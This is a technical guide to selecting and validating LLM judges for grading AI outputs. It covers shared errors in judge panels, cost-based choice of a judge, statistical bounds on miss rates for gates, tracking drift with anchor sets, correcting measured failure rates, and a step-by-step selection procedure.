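No voting rule can correct an error that every judge makes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Paying for better models may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, each developer's more expensive model made many of the same errors as its cheaper one.

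Judges can also disagree often and still add little to one another. The three judges in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had very different pass rates, but the published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6, the most lenient, passed almost everything that either of the others passed. A panel that fails an item only when all three judges fail it would therefore give nearly the same verdicts as Claude alone.

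Letting judges debate may not add information either. Yang and colleagues saw the largest gains when they paired a weak judge with a strong one. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together scored 89.7% on LLMBar, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weak judge may have adopted the strong one's verdicts. The software also counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

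Averaging scores from several judges can help even when the judges share some errors, because their differences in severity partly cancel out. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, averaging three different models brought their scores 35% to 37% closer to the human ones.

### Choosing the judges for each answer

A fixed panel gives a judge the same influence on every answer, including answers of a kind it grades badly. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM Jury-on-Demand, which chooses a new panel for each answer from a pool of ten judges. For each judge and criterion, a small statistical model trained on human-scored examples predicts how likely the judge's score is to be close to the human one, using features such as the text's length, complexity and topic. The system averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight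 to the more reliable ones.

The researchers tested it on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, with three criteria for each. They measured Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the answers identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The system had the highest average in all six combinations. These are the results for whether answers stuck to their retrieved documents:

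| Method | Kendall's tau with human scores |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten judges with fixed weights from a regression | 0.65 |
| New panel for each answer | 0.68 |

The plain average did worse than the best single judge, probably because weak judges counted as much as strong ones. Fixed weights, which also require human scores, accounted for 0.07 of the 0.10 improvement over the plain average. The improvement is in Kendall's tau, which measures how well the system ranks answers, not how strict it is.

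Choosing a new panel helps when judges have different weaknesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, often gave top marks to long answers that their sources didn't support, and the system selected it less often for long answers. But every judge that Li, Wang and colleagues examined closely did worse as answers got longer, and so did the panel. The patterns the system learned carried over only partly to new subject areas, so a team would need human scores from its own area to know whether the system works there.

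## Choosing a judge for a given goal

The right judge for a job is the one whose mistakes cost least there. A team can estimate that cost from the share of faulty answers, the judge's two error rates and the cost of each kind of error:

expected cost per answer = (faulty share × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (sound share × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

Of 1,000 answers, 100 were faulty. Judges E, F and G flagged 60%, 75% and 90% of the faulty answers, and 2%, 5% and 12% of the sound ones. If each sound answer flagged adds 1 to a judge's penalty and each faulty answer missed adds M, the total penalty is 40M + 18 for Judge E, 25M + 45 for Judge F and 10M + 108 for Judge G. The table adds two options that need no judge.

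| Total cost for 1,000 answers | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge E | 58 | 138 | 418 | 4,018 |
| Judge F | 70 | 120 | 295 | 2,545 |
| Judge G | 118 | 138 | 208 | 1,108 |
| Fail everything | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

E is the best judge when a miss is 0.3 to 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, F when it is 1.8 to 4.2 times as bad, and G when it is 4.2 to about 79 times as bad. Below 0.3, it is better to pass every answer than to use a judge, and above about 79, it is better to fail every answer, for example by sending them all to a person. A team therefore doesn't need to know the exact ratio, only to have a good idea of which range it falls in.

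The ranges depend on how common faults are. Moving from one judge to a more cautious one pays off when a miss costs more than

(sound share / faulty share) × (increase in false-alarm rate / increase in hit rate)

times as much as a false alarm. From F to G, that is 9 × 7/15 = 4.2. If only 1% of answers were faulty, it would be 99 × 7/15, or about 46. If half were faulty, it would be less than 0.5. Test sets often contain far more faults than everyday use, so a team that calculates costs from the test set's mix will tend to choose too cautious a judge.

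The comparison also uses each judge's current threshold. If the judges return scores, the team should set each judge's threshold to minimize its cost before comparing them, because E might match G with a different threshold.

### Tracking quality over time

A team that scores a product every week wants changes in the score to reflect changes in the product. A judge that is too severe by the same amount every week does little harm, because the excess cancels out when the team compares two weeks, but random variation and changes in the judge do not cancel out.

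The smallest useful test has three parts. First, the team scores one week's sample several times and compares the spread of the averages with the smallest change it cares about. If the averages vary by 2 points, the team can't detect a 1-point improvement from one run a week. Second, it scores good answers and deliberately worsened copies to confirm that scores fall when quality does. Third, it sets aside a group of human-labelled "anchor" answers. In the essay audit, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect large shifts in severity, but detecting a small shift took about 100. Li fixes the human labels before monitoring starts and keeps the anchor answers out of all other calibration, so nobody tunes the judge on the answers meant to check it.

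*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, argues that a validation result applies to the whole instrument, which includes the prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold as well as the model version. A team that changes any of these should score the anchor set again before comparing new results with old ones. It should also rescore the set regularly, since a provider may change a model without changing its name.

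Choosing the judge whose scores vary least is a common mistake, because steady scores can mean that a judge gives nearly everything the same mark, as Mistral Small 3.2 did with research proposals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports that, as a result, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% dropped out when version 3.2 replaced version 3.1. Choosing the new top 30% at random would have removed about 70% of them.

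### Finding errors

Here the judge mainly needs to discriminate between faulty and sound answers, and the team should test this with two kinds of faults. Natural faults from the team's own system are the kind the judge will encounter in use. Planted faults cover rare but serious errors, and the right verdict on them is known. The test also needs sound answers, including the original version of each answer with a planted fault.

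With 100 faulty answers, a measured hit rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. For planted faults, the team should count a hit only if the judge's explanation names the fault.

Setting the judges' thresholds so that they all flag the same share of sound answers, and then comparing their hit rates (the share of flawed answers each one flags), is better than comparing hit rates alone. Teams often choose the judge with the highest hit rate, but that judge may simply be more cautious and flag more answers of every kind, rather than be better at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

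The test should also match how the team will use the verdicts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, found them less reliable at picking the one good result from a group with four to seven faulty alternatives than at comparing it with a single faulty one. Part of that drop is expected, because a larger group gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that prefers the good result to any one alternative 80% of the time would prefer it to all of five alternatives only 33% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real figure would be higher because every comparison includes the same good result, but a team that wants the best of several answers should still test that task directly.

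It is worth checking where a judge's errors fall before replacing it. Zhu's judge made 85 errors on 130 checklist items, and 25 of those errors were on five items. Rewriting those five items could remove up to 29% of the errors with little effort.

### Blocking bad outputs

A gate that protects users from harmful answers needs evidence that its miss rate is low. If a judge catches all of n faulty answers, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

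1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a judge catches every faulty answer in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5% with 30 faulty answers, 3.0% with 100 and 1.0% with 300. A judge with a miss rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. With 300 faulty answers, one miss raises the bound to 1.6% and three misses raise it to 2.6%.

Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good judges. A judge with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 faulty answers. Allowing up to three misses among about 775 faulty answers gives the same 1% bound and raises that judge's chance of passing to about 46%, but it requires more than twice as many labelled faulty answers.

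Testing several judges and choosing the best one weakens the bound. Suppose ten judges each have a true miss rate of 1% and make independent errors. Each has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 faulty answers, but the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The team should therefore test the chosen judge again on faulty answers that weren't used to choose it. The bound also covers only faults like those in the test, so a judge that catches 300 wrong doses may still miss an invented citation.

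The gate must also let enough good answers through. *Dear Algo* distinguishes three figures for a gate: the share of admitted answers that are good, the share of all answers it admits, and the share of good answers it admits. For Judge G these are 98.8%, 80.2% and 88%. Although nearly all the answers G admits are good, it holds back 198 of every 1,000 answers for review. If reviewers can check only 100, that is too many, and so are the 120 that F holds back.

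A common mistake is to let the judge decide what is safe enough to release. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system that answers questions about labour law, compared this with a threshold set from labelled data. When a language model assigned a trust label directly, the error rate was 14.7%, above the limit the researchers had set. With a calibrated threshold on a trust score, it was 8.1%, within the limit. An any-fail panel is another way to reduce misses, but judges often miss the same faults, so the team should measure the miss rate of the panel as a whole.

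### Passing one test and failing another

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* shows why one successful test is not enough to choose a judge. The study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that marks one answer to each question as better than the others. In one test, judges compared that answer with an exact copy, so the right verdict was a tie. In the other, they compared it with a worse answer of similar length.

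Two Qwen judges took both tests with a neutral prompt and a strict one. The second test required a 95% lower bound of at least 75% on the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the better answer.

| Judge and prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Chose the better answer (lower bound) | Ties, of 204 | Wrong choices, of 204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% (77.9%) | 1 | 35 |
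| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% (53.9%) | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% (83.3%) | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% (74.5%) | 14 | 28 |

All four combinations look perfect on identical answers, but both strict prompts failed the second test. Qwen3.6 missed the required bound by only half a point, so the evidence against it is weak. Qwen2.5 declared a tie in a third of the comparisons, even though one answer was better.

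Whether those ties matter depends on how heavily they are penalized. The study proposes a scoring rule for pairwise judges that penalizes wrong choices, ties and unreadable replies separately. If a wrong choice or an unreadable reply has a penalty of 1, Qwen2.5's strict prompt, which produced one unreadable reply, has a lower total penalty than its neutral prompt when the penalty for a tie is below about 0.27. A tie penalty that low might suit a team that sends ties to a person. For Qwen3.6, the strict prompt produced more ties and more wrong choices, so the neutral prompt is better at any tie penalty.

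An overall pass can also hide a weak area. In a larger test with 485 questions and another Qwen judge, the judge picked the better answer in 79.7% of comparisons when given the strict prompt, and passed. On questions that tested precise instruction-following, the figure was 37.7%. Ties count as failures here, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer the worse answer most of the time. But a team that relied on the overall pass to choose a judge for instruction-following would have chosen this one because of its results on other kinds of questions.

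The strict prompt's failures did not recur with two other judges, which passed the second test on the same 102 questions. The failures therefore depend on the combination of judge and prompt, and strict prompts may be fine in general.

### Choosing without expert labels

Teams often have to narrow down the candidate judges before they can pay for expert grading. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage procedure for this and a trial of it on a coach for dental hygiene students. The stages are to define the criteria, check that the scores are usable, compare the candidates with established judges, look for favouritism, test whether the final decision depends on the judge, and compare the judge with experts. The researchers did not carry out the last stage.

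DeShong and colleagues compared three candidate judges that could run on the institution's own computers with two established judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. All five scored 1,200 responses from small coaching models on seven criteria. A candidate passed on a criterion if its rank correlation with the established judges was not clearly lower than their correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B each passed on six criteria, and Granite 4.2 30B passed on one. The researchers chose Qwen because it was closer to the established judges overall.

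This standard is easy to meet when there is little data. Gemma's correlation on relevance was 0.16 below the baseline of 0.56, but Gemma passed because the margin of error around that difference just reached zero. With fewer responses, the margins would have been wider and more judges would have passed. The baseline was also low on some criteria, and the two established judges had a correlation of only 0.34 on safety. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't show that two judges are equivalent.

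Similarity can't show which judge is right, either. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 121 of 400 responses, and in 39 of those no other judge did. It may have caught errors that the other four missed, or it may have raised false alarms. If the errors are real, choosing the judge most like the others would mean choosing one that misses them. The researchers plan to give these cases to the experts, which is a good use of their limited time.

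Their most useful check was unplanned. It used 35 responses from one coaching model that ran on until they hit the length limit, nearly all with repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Four judges scored these responses much lower for relevance than ordinary ones. Granite gave them 0.98, against 0.99 for ordinary responses, although it did lower its scores for following instructions. This is a better reason to drop Granite than its low correlation with other judges, because anyone can see that these responses are broken without being an expert. Any team can make a similar test by adding unrelated text to a few dozen answers.

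### When agreement with experts hides a disagreement

Choosing the judge that agrees best with experts works only if the experts agree with each other about what they are grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers for a mock Thai bar exam. All had the official grading rules and a model answer.

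Most of the disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner treated it as decisive and gave scores of 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two gave credit for the rest of the reasoning, with scores from 6 to 8. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.3, came near the strict examiner. The three judges that the researchers studied most closely all mentioned the missing section but didn't treat the omission as decisive.

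Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners would filter out the strict reading, because two of the three examiners hold the lenient one. The scores support this. The examiners' average on the three answers is 5.1. A judge that graded like the two lenient examiners would be 1.9 points from that average, and one that graded like the strict examiner would be 3.7 points away. The best match would be a judge that gave each answer about 5, a score no examiner gave.

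The filtering is hypothetical for this group of judges, because none of them consistently graded like the strict examiner. A team that prefers the strict reading would have to write it into the rubric and test whether judges follow it, which the study didn't do. Three disputed answers from one exam question are also too few to show how often judges favour a majority reading elsewhere.

Eight of the judges had taken the exam themselves, and the three with the highest scores were also the three best judges by average correlation with all three examiners: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.68), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.64) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.57). The researchers nevertheless claim that picking judges by their exam results would have selected exactly the wrong models. The judge with the lowest exam score, Grok 4.1 Fast, did lean most strongly towards the two lenient examiners, but that measures which examiners a judge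 sided with, not how well it graded. Fifteen answers are too few to settle the matter, but these results give no reason to avoid judges that did well on the exam.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how many answers are faulty. If x is the true share of faulty answers and y is the share that the judge flags, the formula for y given earlier can be solved for x:

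x = (y − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Judge G flags 19.8% of the 1,000 answers, so x = (0.198 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) = 0.10. Judge E flags 7.8%, which also gives x = (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10. The two judges report pass rates of 80.2% and 92.2%, but after correction both give the true rate of 90%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978. They also show that the direction of the uncorrected error depends on the true rate of faulty answers, so the same judge can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. Judge E overrates a system when more than 4.8% of its answers are faulty and underrates it when fewer are. For Judge G, the threshold is 55%.

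The correction works only if the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, and it becomes useless when the two are close. The clinical-note judge that flagged incomplete and complete notes almost equally often has a gap of only 0.7 points between the two rates, so a one-point change in the share of notes it flags would move the estimate by more than 100 points.

Uncertainty in the two rates also makes the corrected failure rate uncertain. Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen answers, of which 20 are faulty and 180 sound, and Judge G grades 1,000 others. The corrected failure rate is 10%, with a margin of about ±6.5 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The 200 expert labels alone would give 10% ± 4.2 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge here. The correction is more useful when the labelled answers come from an earlier model or a different mix of questions.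 Their share of faults is then a poor guide to the share in the new answers, but the judge's error rates may still apply. The team should check that assumption on a few new answers, because a judge may notice one model's faults more easily than another's.

When the labelled answers do come from the same system, a better method combines the expert labels with the judge's verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the system failure rate, judge hit rate and judge false-alarm rate that together make those labels and verdicts most likely. It also keeps the hit rate and false-alarm rate within ranges calculated from the labelled answers. For example, if a judge caught 18 of 20 labelled faults, the range for its hit rate would be about 78% to 94%.

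For the example with Judge G, their formulas give a margin of about ±3.5 points without these limits. If the team knew both error rates exactly, the margin would be ±2.5, so limits on the rates could not reduce it much below that. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which lowers the typical error by only about 5%. Applying the method separately to answers the judge was more and less confident about reduced the squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

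If the true rates fall outside the limits, the estimate is biased, and collecting more unlabelled answers won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues point out that the false-alarm rate matters most when faults are rare. At a true failure rate of 10%, a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the hit rate. In the simple correction, using 10% instead of 12% for Judge G's false-alarm rate would raise the estimate from 10% to 12.3%, while using 88% instead of 90% for its hit rate would raise it only to 10.3%. A team with rare faults should therefore spend much of its labelling budget on sound answers.

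These methods help a team report a failure rate or compare models, but they don't correct individual verdicts. A judge used as a gate will still block the same sound answers and release the same faulty ones.

### A selection procedure

1. **Define the decision.** Write down what the verdicts will be used for, roughly how many answers are faulty, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Set the pass requirements now. DeShong and colleagues chose one of their cut-offs after seeing the results, and although other cut-offs would have given the same outcome, a team can't count on that.
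2. **Settle the rubric.** Have two experts grade a few dozen answers separately. Where they disagree because the rubric is silent, whoever is responsible for the rubric should add a rule. Use ordinary code for anything that code can check.
3. **Collect labelled answers.** Include natural faults, planted faults and sound answers, and put some of each aside for a final check. A gate with a 1% limit on misses needs at least 300 faulty answers in that final set.
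4. **Check that the output is usable.** Fix each candidate's full set-up and look for missing, unreadable and constant scores. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, one judge wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting that broke the required format, so the researchers reported no error rates for it.
5. **Run the test that fits the goal.** Set each judge's threshold, calculate its cost with the real share of faults, and compare it with passing everything and failing everything. Look at the results for each rubric item and each type of question as well as the total.
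6. **Choose, then confirm once.** If the best candidates are too close to separate, take the cheaper or more repeatable one. Run it on the answers set aside in step 3. If it fails, collect new answers before testing another candidate.
7. **Keep checking.** Score the anchor set regularly and have experts grade a random sample of new answers, including some that the judge passed. Otherwise nobody will discover its misses.

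If no candidate judge meets the requirements, supplying a missing document or rule may be enough. Adding more judges is less promising, because they may share the same errors, as the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did.

It may be better to let the judge decide only the cases where it is reliable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures how uncertain a judge is about each verdict. The paper uses answers with known verdicts to find the highest uncertainty at which the upper bound on the judge's error rate stays within a chosen limit. If uncertainty is higher than that, the judge searches the web and tries again under a second limit. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the answer for human review.

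This can leave a lot of work for people. With an allowed error rate of 20%, about 45% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on trivia answers were accepted before it searched the web. Badshah and colleagues prove the guarantee for thresholds fixed in advance. Searching through many thresholds on the same data weakens it, so they also report a stricter version that allows for the search. Their error rate counts misses and false alarms together. A team building a gate should apply the same method to the passing verdicts alone, since those determine what reaches users.

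If too few verdicts qualify, the remaining options are to have people review every answer or to release the answers unchecked. In the example with 10% faulty answers, reviewing everything becomes better than using Judge G once a miss is about 79 times as bad as a false alarm. With a weaker judge, that ratio would be lower.
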